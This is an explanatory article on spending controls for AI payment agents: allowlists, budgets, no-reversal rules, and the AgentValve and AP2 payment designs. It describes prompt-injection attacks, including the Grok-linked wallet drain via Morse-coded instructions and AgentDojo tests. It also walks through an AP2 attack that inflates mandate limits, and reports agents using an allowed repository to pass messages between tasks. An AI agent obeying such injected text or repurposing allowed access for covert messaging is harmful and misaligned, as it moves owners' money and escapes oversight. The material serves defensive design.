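An allowlist names the only payees, assets or contracts the agent may deal with, and the enforcement point refuses everything else. A blocklist names the ones the agent must avoid and allows everything else. If the licence firm lists three software suppliers and the reseller isn't one of them, the enforcement point refuses every $0.50 swap, and the day's loss falls from $200 to zero. If the reseller is on the list, the agent makes all 400 swaps and loses $200.

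Unlike a cap or a quota, an allowlist needs no running total, because it gives the same answer for all 400 swaps. It has no midnight reset to exploit, and ten copies of an agent can read the same list at once without overspending. But its protection depends on whom the owner lists. Suppose one owner in twenty mistakenly lists an exploiter. The average loss is $10 a day per owner, but that one owner bears all of it, losing $200 a day until somebody notices.

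### What a list can name

The narrowest lists name individual payees. Solana, a blockchain with its own payments platform, lets a wallet's owner list up to 500 addresses, each entered separately. An empty list means no restriction, so an owner who deletes the last approved address allows payments to any address. A mandate issued without a payee restriction also allows payments to anyone.

Payment card controls usually apply to broader groups, such as merchant categories. Stripe lets an owner allow only certain merchant categories or block certain ones. Its controls for individual merchants are in private preview. Airwallex's *Merchant Brand Controls* describes lists by brand as well as by category, and notes that a category is assigned to the transaction, not the merchant. Category lists are a poor defence against the licence reseller, because a list that allows software purchases also allows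 purchases from the reseller.

A blockchain wallet can also send money or instructions to a contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Circle, which offers wallets for AI agents, has separate allowlists and blocklists for recipients of its digital dollars and for contracts. An owner who restricts only the recipients may leave the agent free to spend through a contract. Circle confirms each change to these lists with a code sent to the email address for the agent's session, so an agent that can read that inbox might be able to approve its own changes.

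A list of permitted assets can stop a money pump even if the reseller is an approved payee. Suppose the firm allows its agent to acquire only licences A and B. The agent pays $0.50 to trade A for B, then loses no more to the pump because it prefers B to A and may not buy C. But the firm can no longer get licence C, and the reseller can still overcharge for B. The enforcement point also has to identify what the agent is buying, which is easier for tokens on a blockchain than for software licences.

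### Payments to strangers

A recipient allowlist works best against an attacker the owner has never dealt with. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offering agents put up a deposit and promise that their agents will follow certain rules, including a recipient allowlist. If the agent's records show a broken promise, the user receives money from the deposit.

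Hua and colleagues tested such lists on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, some of which try to make an agent send the attacker money or private information. The lists contained the recipients in the agent's structured records before the attack. Across two models, the lists caught 399 of 427 successful attacks, or about 93%. They also raised false alarms in 16 of 194 runs without a successful attack. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request, but the address wasn't in the records used to make the list. The researchers checked the runs afterwards, but an enforcement point with the same lists would have refused that email.

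They also discuss nine real incidents, two of which involved payments. In May 2026, an attacker targeted a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that widened its permissions, then had Grok decode a message in Morse code. The decoded message was an instruction to Bankrbot, a bot that could spend from the wallet, to send the attacker three billion DRB tokens, and Bankrbot sent them. The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr, the company behind the bot, later said that about 80% of the funds had been returned, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

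An allowlist without the attacker's address would have stopped this transfer, however the attacker persuaded Grok. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, as it stood in August, describes default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, and a recipient allowlist that is off by default. A $500 limit in May would have limited the first day's loss to about 0.3% of the value taken. Either control would have helped only if the gift of a membership token could not also change it.

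The other case, in February 2026, involved Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with its own wallet. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, worth about $320. The agent sent the stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. Hua and colleagues treat this as an error, though SolanaFloor reported that some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

A recipient list would have blocked this transfer too, but it would have been a poor fit for Lobstar Wilde, which could hardly have listed its recipients in advance. The agent later gave away roughly $500 worth of tokens to people who had written poems or visited landmarks for it. A $500 per-transaction cap would have allowed the $320 gift and blocked the $450,000 one.

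Both incidents were single large transfers, so they are weak evidence about repeated small ones. The $500 cap would have prevented almost all of either loss, but it would not stop any of the licence reseller's swaps.

### Exploiters already on the list

In another of the incidents, OpenAI had given some agents access to a software repository for downloading packages, and the agents used it to exchange messages between separate tasks. Hua and colleagues point out that a destination allowlist would not have flagged this, because the repository was on it. A rule that allowed the agents only to read from the repository could have flagged the misuse.

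A marketplace creates the same difficulty for payments. Suppose the licence firm lists a large software marketplace, and the reseller opens a shop there. If the marketplace collects the money and passes it on, the wallet records the same payee for every shop, and all 400 swaps go through. The firm could also list individual sellers if the payment data identify them. Otherwise it has to treat the marketplace as only partly trusted and limit the amount or number of payments to it.

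Exchanges on a blockchain raise a similar problem, because an approved exchange contract may give access to trading pools that anyone can set up. The attacker in Ghosh's wallet experiment ran such a pool. Unless the owner also lists which pools or tokens are allowed, approving the exchange may let the agent trade in an attacker's pool.

A seller can also start exploiting the agent after the owner has listed it. Suppose a supplier gets onto the list by charging $9.50 for a part, then raises the price to $10.00 without its costs rising. The payee hasn't changed, so the enforcement point still approves the purchases. The owner could add a maximum price for each item, but the enforcement point would then also refuse purchases above that price when the supplier could justify the increase.

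The firm can end the overcharging by removing the supplier from the list, but someone has to notice it first. If an employee reviews the list once a week, an overcharging supplier that collects $200 a day can take $1,400 between reviews. A daily cap of $20 on payments to that supplier would limit the total to $140.

### One exploiter under many names

Blocklists are weak against an exploiter that can change its name. If the firm blocks the reseller's account every evening and the reseller opens another every morning, the firm still loses $200 a day. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. An allowlist resists it because a new name isn't on the list, but it also blocks honest new suppliers that might have offered a better price.

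Some owners may want software to add sellers with good reputations to the allowlist automatically. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, cite measurements that suggest this is unwise, at least on the public registers studied. These registers follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing AI agents and their reviews on a blockchain. On three blockchains, between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers showed signs of belonging to a coordinated campaign. Their accounts had first received money from the same source as other reviewers' accounts, which suggests coordination but does not prove it.

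A false review is also very cheap. One top rating lifted the median rated agent above a score of 90, the threshold used in the study, and the median fee for submitting one ranged from $0.0027 to $0.055. Even at the higher fee, the licence reseller could pay for nine reviews with the $0.50 from one swap. If good reviews were enough to get a seller onto the allowlist, each new account could qualify for a few cents.

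### Separate budgets that add up

An owner who isn't sure about the sellers on a list can give each one its own budget, such as $20 a day. Like separate quotas, these budgets add up, so a reseller with ten listed accounts could still take $200. With k payees, a budget of b for each and a total cap of B, the most the agent can spend in a period is

**L ≤ min(B, k × b)**

Without an aggregate ceiling, which limits payments to all payees together, the total an agent may spend grows every time someone adds a payee. *Amend a mandate*, part of the payments company Dakota's documentation, therefore requires anyone adding a payee to an existing mandate to make sure it has such a ceiling, which they can set in the same amendment. Dakota's mandates for agents are still in early access.

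Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, even though the list stays the same length. Suppose the mandate has one payee with a $20 daily budget. Once the agent spends it, someone replaces that payee with another of the reseller's accounts, which has an unused budget. If ten accounts were listed in turn on the same day, the agent could spend $200. Removing a payee is always allowed, since it can only lower what the agent may spend.

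The ceiling can be an amount or a number of payments. With a limit of $20 per payee and 40 payments a day, the agent could spend at most $800 a day, regardless of the number of payees. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* explains that the company tracks the individual and aggregate limits separately and that a payment must satisfy both.

Dakota also keeps the record of past spending when an owner changes a limit. Previously, the owner had to cancel the mandate and create another, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Now an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit has $11,000 left if the owner raises the limit to $20,000. Changing the period, asset or network still requires a new mandate, so the agent probably still gets a fresh budget after those changes. But another authorized person has to sign every change, and neither the reseller nor the agent can make one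 alone.

Separate limits for each asset add up in the same way. Solana applies a wallet's daily limit to each token independently, so a limit of 1,000 lets a wallet send 1,000 digital dollars and 1,000 SOL. At about $80 per SOL, the price implied by the request to Lobstar Wilde, the wallet could send about $81,000 in a day.

### AgentValve

A cap on total spending protects a single owner, but agents choosing unfamiliar sellers in an open market need another way to decide whom to trust. AgentValve, a blockchain payment system, treats trust as a limited amount of money that one agent is willing to risk on another. A payment works as follows.

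1. Software looks for one or more chains of trust from the buyer to the seller. Together, the chains must have enough unused capacity for the whole payment.
2. A contract on the blockchain checks the route, pays the seller and reserves the capacity of every link that the payment uses.
3. The buyer rates the purchase. A good rating releases the reserved capacity and adds the value of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller. A neutral rating only releases the capacity, and a bad one removes it permanently.
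4. If the buyer gives no rating before a deadline, the contract treats the rating as neutral.

Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest one, which then creates four false identities. Every payment from the honest agents to any of these identities has to cross one of the two $10 links. The dishonest agent can declare that its identities trust one another with $1,000 each, but the honest agents still have no more than $20 at risk. In general, the guarantee is

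**F(t) ≤ C(t)**

where F(t) is the most that honest agents can lose on unresolved payments and on any further payments the system would approve at time t, and C(t) is the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. A new seller can buy some initial trust for a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity it receives, so dividing the fee among many false identities gains nothing.

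Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a network of 1,055 account owners and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They added up to 10,000 false identities behind a fixed set of links. The amount at risk stayed the same, while two simple policies based on overall reputation would have allowed 10,000 times as much. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires.

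Approving a payment to a seller the buyer already trusts directly costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer, and rating the purchase costs extra. The approval fee is minor for a $100 purchase, but it would add 8% to 42% to a $0.50 licence swap.

The system also refuses many payments while the network is small. The researchers sampled 100 possible payments between account owners already connected by some chain of trust. For 44 of them, the network lacked the capacity whatever route the software chose. With the loosest routing limits shown for the sample, the system approved 50. Only 1.8% of all possible pairs had any connection, so two account owners picked at random usually couldn't trade. Random pairs may be too harsh a test, because 87% of the transfers in the data went to someone the buyer had paid before. In a much denser simulated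 network of 8,192 agents, the system approved all 100 sampled payments under the same routing limits.

The guarantee holds at each moment but does not limit losses over time. If the licence firm extends $20 of trust to the reseller and never rates a swap, the reserved $20 becomes available again after each deadline. With a one-day deadline, the firm could lose about $20 a day, or $600 in a month. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fraud can continue in this way when buyers fail to recognize it.

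The licence agent prefers each licence to the one before, so it would probably rate each swap as good, which is worse than giving no rating. Each good rating releases the reserved fifty cents and adds another fifty cents of trust. After 400 swaps, the reseller has collected $200 and the firm's trust in the reseller has grown by $200. A bad rating would permanently remove that trust, but to give one the agent would have to see that it had lost money, and no single swap looks like a loss to it.

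## Rules against reversing trades

The licence agent's loss is visible only when it gets back a licence it held before and has less money than it had then. Under a no-reversal rule, the enforcement point checks for this and refuses the trade. Opening accounts under new names doesn't help the reseller, because the check depends on what the agent holds, not on who is selling.

### A ledger of past holdings

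The enforcement point needs a separate ledger for licence swaps, because top-ups and other purchases also change the account balance, so comparing balances isn't enough. The ledger records P, the net amount the agent has paid in swaps so far. For each licence the agent has held, it also records the value of P when the agent last acquired that licence. P and the entry for licence A both start at zero.

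When the agent asks to swap its licence for licence X at a fee f, the enforcement point takes these steps.

1. It looks for an entry for X.
2. If it finds one, and P + f is higher than that entry, it refuses the swap.
3. Otherwise it approves the swap, replaces P with P + f and writes the new P as the entry for X.

| Swap requested | P + f | Entry for the new licence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $0.50 | None | Approved |
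| B to C | $1.00 | None | Approved |
| C to A | $1.50 | $0.00 | Refused |

The loss stops at $1.00. In a ring of n items it stops after n − 1 payments. If no fee may exceed m, the most the agent can lose is

**L ≤ (n − 1) × m**

The agent can return to an item only if P is no higher than when it held that item before, so P can reach a new high only when the agent acquires an item for the first time. This can happen at most n − 1 times, and each time adds at most m, so P can rise at most (n − 1)m above its starting value, regardless of the number or order of offers.

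The rule does not undo the first two swaps, so the agent still holds C, which may suit the firm less than A did. The enforcement point also has to keep the ledger from one day to the next. If it clears the ledger every midnight, the agent can make two more swaps each day and lose $30 in a month.

An agent that never chooses anything it considers worse than an option it has turned down can end up with no permitted choice if its preferences are circular. The no-reversal rule avoids this because it depends only on prices for the same licence, not on the agent's preferences, and always allows the agent to keep what it has.

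No deployed payment product for AI agents is known to offer a rule against reversing trades, though an unpublicised one may exist. One obstacle is that a card or bank payment shows how much money went to the reseller, but usually not which licence the agent gave up in the trade. The rule would be easier to apply in a blockchain wallet that holds both the money and the goods.

### Holding periods and price lists

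A minimum holding period makes the agent keep each item for a set time before trading it away. With a one-day period, the licence agent makes one swap a day and loses $15 in a month. The enforcement point needs only the date of each acquisition, but the rule will also block a useful change on the day after a bad one. The limit applies to each licence separately, so a firm with 50 licences could still lose $25 a day.

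A fixed price limit sets the most the agent may pay for an item. For swaps, the firm can write a price list that gives every licence a value v, and let the agent pay no more than v(new) − v(old). Over any series of swaps the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

**total paid ≤ v(last licence) − v(first licence)**

If a series of swaps returns the agent to the licence it started with, the starting and final values are the same, so the agent can't lose anything. If the firm values all three licences at $100, the agent may not pay for any swap. If the firm mistakenly values C at $105, the reseller can collect the extra $5 once. To collect it again, the reseller must first get the agent to trade C away, and the agent may not swap C for A without receiving at least $5.

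Lanier and colleagues set out a result in revealed-preference theory that explains why this works. A buyer's purchases contain no money pump exactly when a single well-behaved valuation accounts for all of them, meaning that the buyer always chooses the basket whose value exceeds its price by the most. The price list imposes a single valuation, whatever the agent's own preferences are.

The table compares these controls. In the row for the $0.10 limit, the reseller lowers its fee to $0.10 and carries on.

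| Control | Loss on the first day | Loss in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No-reversal rule, lasting ledger | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| No-reversal rule, ledger cleared daily | $1.00 | $30.00 |
| Holding period of one day | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| Price limit of $0.10 a swap | $40.00 | $1,200.00 |
| Price list with equal values | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Price limits are also the only controls here that reduce steady overcharging, where the agent never reverses a trade. If a supplier charges $10.00 for a part worth $9.50, a limit of $9.60 cuts the loss on 400 parts from $200 to $40. The firm should not tie the limit to the last price paid, because a limit 3% above that price would let a patient supplier double its price in 24 purchases.

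### Money pump measures as an alarm

An owner who doesn't want to block reversals could have software look for them afterwards. Economists already have a measure for this. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, compare what a household buys at different times. If it buys one basket when another was cheaper, it apparently prefers the first. If it later buys the second when the first was cheaper, the two choices form a cycle. For a cycle of baskets x₁ to xₙ, bought at prices p₁ to pₙ, the money pump index is

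**MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ]**

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The top line is what a trader could make by reordering the purchases, and the bottom line is what the household spent. A trader who makes $2 from a buyer who spends $10 gives an index of 20%.

Echenique and colleagues studied the food purchases of 494 American households over two years in the early 1990s. The records of 396 households, or 80%, contained at least one cycle, so an alarm that went off at any cycle would have flagged most of these ordinary shoppers. The average index was only about 6%, or roughly $12.80 on a month's food. The researchers had shelf prices but incomplete data on coupons, and the resulting price errors could statistically account for every cycle.

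Raising the threshold to 10% would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss the licence reseller. Suppose each licence costs about $100, and each swap means buying the new one for $100.50 and selling the old one for $100. A full circle of three swaps loses $1.50 on purchases of $301.50, so the index is 0.5%. Further circles don't raise it, because the loss and the spending grow in proportion.

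A total in dollars suits the purpose better than the average over cycles that Echenique and colleagues use. Lanier and colleagues compute such a total by adding up everything a trader could have extracted over the whole record. It grows by $1.50 with each circle, so an alarm set at $5 would go off at the twelfth swap, about 40 minutes after the first.

The total is also easier to compute. A record of 26 periods contains about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment on their paper, also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the mean and median index are computationally hard to find in large datasets. For the total, software can solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. It gives each purchase t a value uₜ and an amount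 of waste εₜ, which can't be negative, and makes the total waste as small as possible while keeping

**uₛ ≤ uₜ + pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) + εₜ**

for every pair of purchases s and t. This means that the buyer could not have gained more than εₜ by choosing basket s at time t. The smallest total waste equals the most a trader could have extracted. A day of 400 swaps gives about 160,000 such conditions, which an ordinary computer can handle.

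Both measures need prices for the options the buyer did not choose. A supermarket displays these prices, but a reseller that quotes one swap at a time does not, so the software would have to skip some comparisons and might miss cycles. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it.

### Relabelled licences and several accounts

The no-reversal rule depends on recognising a licence when it comes back. If the reseller renames A on every circle, each licence looks new and all 400 swaps go through. The firm could use an asset allowlist, which fixes n, or identify licences by their terms instead of their names. Matching the terms exactly isn't enough, because a licence with 365 days left today has 364 tomorrow.

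A more robust check refuses any licence that is no better on any recorded term than one the agent held when P was lower. This catches a licence that has lost a day. The reseller can get around it by adding something trivial each time, such as a seat the firm doesn't need. To stop that, the firm has to value seats, days and support, which means keeping a price list again.

A firm with several accounts of its own faces a different problem. Suppose three accounts keep separate ledgers and can transfer licences among themselves. The first swaps A for B, the second swaps B for C, and the third swaps C for A. The firm has paid $1.50 and ends up with the licence it started with, but no ledger contains a repeat.

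Futures exchanges have a similar problem with wash trades, in which an owner trades with itself and makes a market look busier than it is. The rules against this protect other traders, but the exchange still has to recognise when several accounts have the same owner. *CME Globex Self-Match Prevention* describes an optional check on the platform of CME Group, a large exchange operator. The owner registers an identifier, which can cover accounts at different brokers, and attaches it to each order. If a buy order and a sell order with the same identifier are about to trade, the system cancels one of them, by default the one that was already waiting. The check doesn't apply to orders without the identifier, or to any orders when the market opens.

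The written rule covers more trades than the software does. Under CME Group's *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2016), an owner can break the rule by trading at nearly the same price, using two brokers, or sending both orders to the same third party. But a violation also depends on what the trader intended or should have known, which investigators can ask about but a wallet can't check.

Automated traders sometimes end up on both sides of their own trades. At the start of a sudden swing in US government bond prices on October 15, 2014, firms' trades with themselves made up 14.9% of cash trades and 11.5% of futures trades in 10-year Treasury products, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015). CME had offered its optional check for more than a year by then.

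Since August 2014, FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has required firms to have procedures to look for and prevent a pattern of self-trades by related algorithms (*Regulatory Notice 14-28*, 2014). FINRA presumes that algorithms within the same smallest unit of a firm's controls are related, unless the firm can show otherwise. It generally accepts isolated self-trades and sets no numerical threshold for a pattern. An owner of several agents could sensibly presume that they are related too, and give them all one ledger.

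A shared ledger is harder to run across different providers. Markets Media's *DMIST Publishes Final Standard for Self-Match Prevention* (2025) reports that exchanges' checks against self-trading differed enough to cause problems for brokers, and that an industry body published a common standard only in November 2025.

### Round-trip limits for human investors

The best evidence on restricting quick reversals comes from mutual funds. A fund usually buys and sells its own shares at one price a day, which may be out of date. Some traders moved in and out repeatedly to profit from this at the expense of the other investors. *Mutual Fund Redemption Fees*, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on such trading in 2005, cites an estimate that active traders in international funds gained more than $420 million this way in 26 months.

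Under that rule, according to FindLaw's January 2025 copy, a fund's board must either approve a fee on quick redemptions or decide that the fund doesn't need one. The fee may not exceed 2%, and the period it covers must be at least seven days. Brokers that pool their customers' orders must identify those customers if the fund asks, and must block any who the fund finds are breaking its trading policies. Money market funds, exchange-listed funds and funds that openly permit short-term trading are exempt.

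The fees seem to have had some effect. *Daily Mutual Fund Flows and Redemption Policies* (Greene, Hodges and Rakowski, 2007) followed 58 funds that introduced a fee between 2000 and 2003 and found that daily flows of money became less volatile. *Redemption Fees and the Risk-Adjusted Performance of International Equity Mutual Funds* (Ismailescu and Morey, 2012) found that international funds performed better after introducing fees.

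In Financial Planning's *Value of Anti-Market Timer Redemption Fees Questioned*, a Morningstar analyst recalls finding no statistical evidence that redemption fees worked, and another observer thinks it more effective to limit investors to, say, four round trips a year or to shut them out. InvestmentNews' *Growing number of mutual funds charge redemption fees* reports that Fidelity reserved the right to stop investors who moved in and out of a fund more than four times a year. If the licence firm let its agent return to licence A four times a year, the agent could complete four circles and make two more swaps, losing $7 in total.

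When the agent is the victim, charging a fee for a reversing trade is a poor substitute for blocking it. The mutual fund keeps the fee, which compensates the investors who stay. A fee on the licence agent's reversals would fall on the firm that the reseller is already exploiting, and an agent that prefers A strongly enough might pay it.

Effective limits can disappear if customers dislike them. In IMF (2015) data, redemption fees reduced withdrawals in periods of stress, but the fees had declined over the previous 15 years because funds were competing for investors.

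Regulators have also dropped an American limit on round trips. Under FINRA's old rule, a "day trade" meant buying and selling the same security on the same day in a margin account, which allows trading with borrowed money. A customer who made four or more day trades in five business days generally had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. New requirements based on the customer's actual exposure began to replace this rule on June 4, 2026, and FINRA (2026) gives brokers until October 20, 2027 to finish the change.

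The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026), gives the reasons. A main argument for the old rule was that commissions would consume the returns of people who traded too often. FINRA considers that argument largely obsolete now that many customers pay no commission, but it still applies to an agent that pays $0.50 a swap.

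Investors also complained that the rule could keep them in losing positions, since selling on the same day would count as a day trade. Others mentioned "firm hopping", where customers caught by the rule moved to another broker. One commenter wanted to keep strong rules because free trading and social media encourage inexperienced people to take risks.

### Honest reversals

The no-reversal rule allows a return for a full refund, because the agent ends up with what it held before and the same amount of money. Consumers in the European Union, for example, can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days. But the rule blocks a return that carries a restocking fee. If the agent swaps licence A for licence B, finds that B doesn't work and must pay $5 to get A back, the enforcement point refuses the trade, and the firm is left with a licence it can't use.

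Restocking looks like a losing reversal if the ledger records only balances. An agent that starts with 20 data credits, uses 15 and buys 15 more ends up with 20 credits and less money. But the firm benefited from the 15 credits it used, so the enforcement point should apply the rule only to things the agent sells or trades away.

Changes in market price are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent sells five shares at $50 to bring a portfolio back to its target mix. Later the other investments rise faster, and the agent has to buy five shares back at $52. The two trades cost the agent $10, and the rule would refuse the second even though nobody took advantage of the agent. Comparing each trade with the current market price would avoid this for shares, but the three licences have no market price.

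The firm can instead permit limited losses on reversals. For each losing reversal, the enforcement point would deduct from an allowance the amount by which P + f exceeds the old entry, then raise the entry to the new P. In the licence example, each return to an earlier licence uses $1.50 of the allowance, because the agent has paid three fees since it last acquired that licence. An allowance of $10 therefore permits six more swaps after the first two, and the total loss rises from $1 to $4.

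The enforcement point could also clear the ledger every 90 days. The firm would then wait at most 90 days to go back to an old licence, and the reseller could collect about $4 a year.

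## How payment systems carry out these limits

A daily cap works only if someone or something keeps a running total of spending. For the licence agent, this could be the program around the model, the company that holds its wallet keys, the payment firm that checks its mandates, the bank that issued its card, or a contract on a blockchain. An agent or a careless owner can get around the cap more easily with some of these than with others.

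### One swap from request to settlement

Suppose the firm lets its agent pay the reseller through AP2, with nobody present to approve each payment. AP2 divides the work among a shopping agent, a merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider and a trusted surface. The credential provider supplies the card or account details, and the trusted surface is an approval screen that no language model may run. A $0.50 swap then works as follows.

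1. Before any trading starts, the firm approves a set of limits on the trusted surface. The signed limits form an open mandate.
2. The reseller prepares the order and signs it.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate, which fixes the order, the payee and the exact amount.
4. The credential provider compares the closed mandate with the limits in the open one, as does the card network if there is one. If the payment fits, the provider releases a payment credential.
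5. The reseller checks that the order is something the firm allowed the agent to buy, then asks its processor to take the money.
6. The processor checks that the credential belongs to this order, takes payment and issues a signed receipt.

AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to deal with customers.

If a payment fails the check in step 4, the credential provider must send the agent a receipt with an error. AP2 doesn't require anyone to tell the owner, so the firm learns of the refusal only if its own software collects the receipts.

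The table shows where a firm could have the running total kept.

| Who keeps the total | Which copies share it | What starts a new total | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Copies that use the same database | A restart, unless the software saves the total | The software doesn't send the payment |
| The wallet or key holder | Copies that use the same wallet | A second wallet | The wallet doesn't sign |
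| The mandate verifier | Copies that use the same open mandate | A new open mandate | The agent gets an error receipt |
| The card issuer or network | Copies that use the same card | A new card | The issuer declines the charge |
| A smart contract | Copies that draw on the same allowance | A new allowance | The transfer fails |

A firm can use several of these limits at once, but each applies only to payments that go through the system enforcing it. An agent with a $60 mandate and a card with a $500 daily limit can spend at most $60 under the mandate, but if it can also type the card number into an ordinary checkout page, it can spend up to $500 a day.

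### The limits in an AP2 mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of constraint that an open mandate may contain. Four matter most for limiting repeated losses. The amount range sets the smallest and largest single payment, and the budget caps the total spent. Allowed payees is an allowlist of merchants. Agent recurrence lets the agent use the mandate more than once, at a frequency from "on demand" to annual, and can also set a maximum number of payments.

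The budget caps total spending over the life of the mandate, so the verifier adds each new payment to the amounts it has already approved. A verifier that keeps no records could still check the signature, the amount range and the payee, but not the budget. The table shows how each constraint would affect the licence reseller if the mandate had no other effective limit and the fee stayed at $0.50.

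| Constraint | What the verifier must remember | Most the reseller can take in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range up to $5 | Nothing | $6,000 |
| Allowed payees, without the reseller | Nothing | $0 |
| Recurrence on demand, no maximum | Nothing | $6,000 |
| Daily recurrence | Time of the last payment | $15 |
| Recurrence on demand, at most 10 payments | Number of payments | $5 |
| Budget of $60, recurrence on demand | Total approved | $60 |

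All these constraints are optional. A mandate that allows payments of up to $0.50 on demand, with no maximum number and no budget, is valid and covers all 400 daily swaps. AP2's worked example limits the agent to $200, one merchant and one hour. It has no recurrence or budget because it is for a single purchase.

None of the eight constraints is a daily or weekly spending cap. A firm that wants to allow $60 a day in small payments could issue a new $60 mandate every morning, but the software that issues the mandates would have to enforce the daily limit, because each mandate starts with a full budget. If it issues two by mistake, the agent can spend $120. Copies of an agent cause a similar problem if each has its own signing key, because an open mandate names the key that may use it. Ten copies would need ten mandates, with a combined budget of $600.

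AP2 also lets developers define new constraints if they specify how to evaluate them. Developers could add a rolling daily cap this way. They could also add a no-reversal rule, but whoever enforced it would need a ledger of past licences and would have to see which licence the agent was buying.

That second requirement is a problem because AP2 has different parties check the payment and the goods. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, while the merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. In the licence example the merchant is the reseller, so the party that profits from the cycle would be responsible for preventing it. The merchant's check can prevent mistakes, but a dishonest merchant can skip it. The firm could still use the signed mandate later as evidence that the order broke the rules.

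The budget rule leaves some details to whoever builds the verifier. It has no step for returning money to the budget after a failed payment or a refund, which is cautious but means that failed payments can use up the budget. The rule also doesn't specify how two verifiers would share a total. If a mandate lets the agent pay through two credential providers and each counts only its own payments, the agent can spend $120 on a $60 budget. The firm can prevent this by using another of the constraints to name a single card.

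Limits can also fail because of confusion over units. AP2 defines both payment amounts and the amount range in cents, but its example of a range has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. It gives no unit for the budget, and its example is 1000.00. If a firm wrote 6,000 to mean $60 and the verifier read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $6,000.

### Valid signatures on bad limits

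A verifier can enforce a mandate perfectly and still let through a payment the owner never wanted, if somebody influenced the limits before the owner signed them. This is the main lesson of *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed security study of AP2 so far. It examined version 0.2 in five possible system designs and listed 48 threats, eight of which rated "High" in at least one design.

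In one of their attacks, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50.

1. A software update has changed the instructions of a second agent, whose job is to compare proposed limits with the user's request. It used to raise an alarm at any difference but now accepts differences that seem justified.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
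3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the open mandate, which now has an $80 maximum and no list of allowed payees.
4. The checking agent raises no alarm. The approval screen presents the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

Every signature is genuine and $80 is within the signed limit, so the credential provider has no reason to refuse. The licence reseller could do the same by persuading the agent to request permission for on-demand payments of up to $5 each "to cover taxes". If the request set no overall budget and the firm approved it without noticing, the mandate would not limit the total.

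Aviv and colleagues propose remedies that don't depend on the model's judgement. Fixed code should compare the proposed limits with the user's own, and text from a merchant should never count as a reason to raise a maximum or drop a restriction. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and flag a mandate that has no list of payees. For repeated payments, it would also need to flag a missing budget or an unlimited number of uses.

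Another attack avoids version 0.2. The attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant with an address in which the digit 1 replaces a letter l. If the agent's software accepts the near match, it connects to a service that supports only version 0.1, which lacks the newer defences against reuse. The software can prevent this by requiring an exact match and cancelling the purchase if there isn't one.

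The ratings measure how severe each threat could be under a fixed rubric, not how often it occurs. Each score is 0.97 times the average of a standard rating for software vulnerabilities and a rating for ten features of AI agents. Misleading text that reaches the agent before signing is rated 8.3 and 6.5, so it scores 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0 for "High". Reusing a mandate, which is closer to the licence problem, scores 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents acting at once, both of which are "Medium". One person assigned the original scores, but when eight others rated a sample of 25 threats, 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band.

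The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 and had to build their own, so their attacks show what can happen in a system with particular weaknesses, not what happens in real shops. They also wrote a scanner to find such weaknesses. It found all six threats tested in one design, but only three of five in a design with several cooperating agents. It missed the misleading text and a threat in which each agent takes a valid step but the steps together exceed what the user wanted, much as each licence swap is acceptable but the series is not.

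### Wallet policies and x402

Many agents will make small payments without a mandate, for example through x402, a web payment protocol named after the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". When an agent requests a paid page or service, the server replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment authorization attached. Each exchange covers only one payment, so something outside the protocol has to track the agent's total spending.

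Fireblocks, a company that holds cryptocurrency keys for businesses, warns in its documentation that the code of its x402 agent sets no spending limit per payment or per period. The agent can check whether its vault (the account it pays from) contains enough money, but if it does, the agent pays whatever the merchant asks. The limits are in Fireblocks' policy rules, which still apply if somebody takes over the agent's computer, because the agent never holds the keys and must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment.

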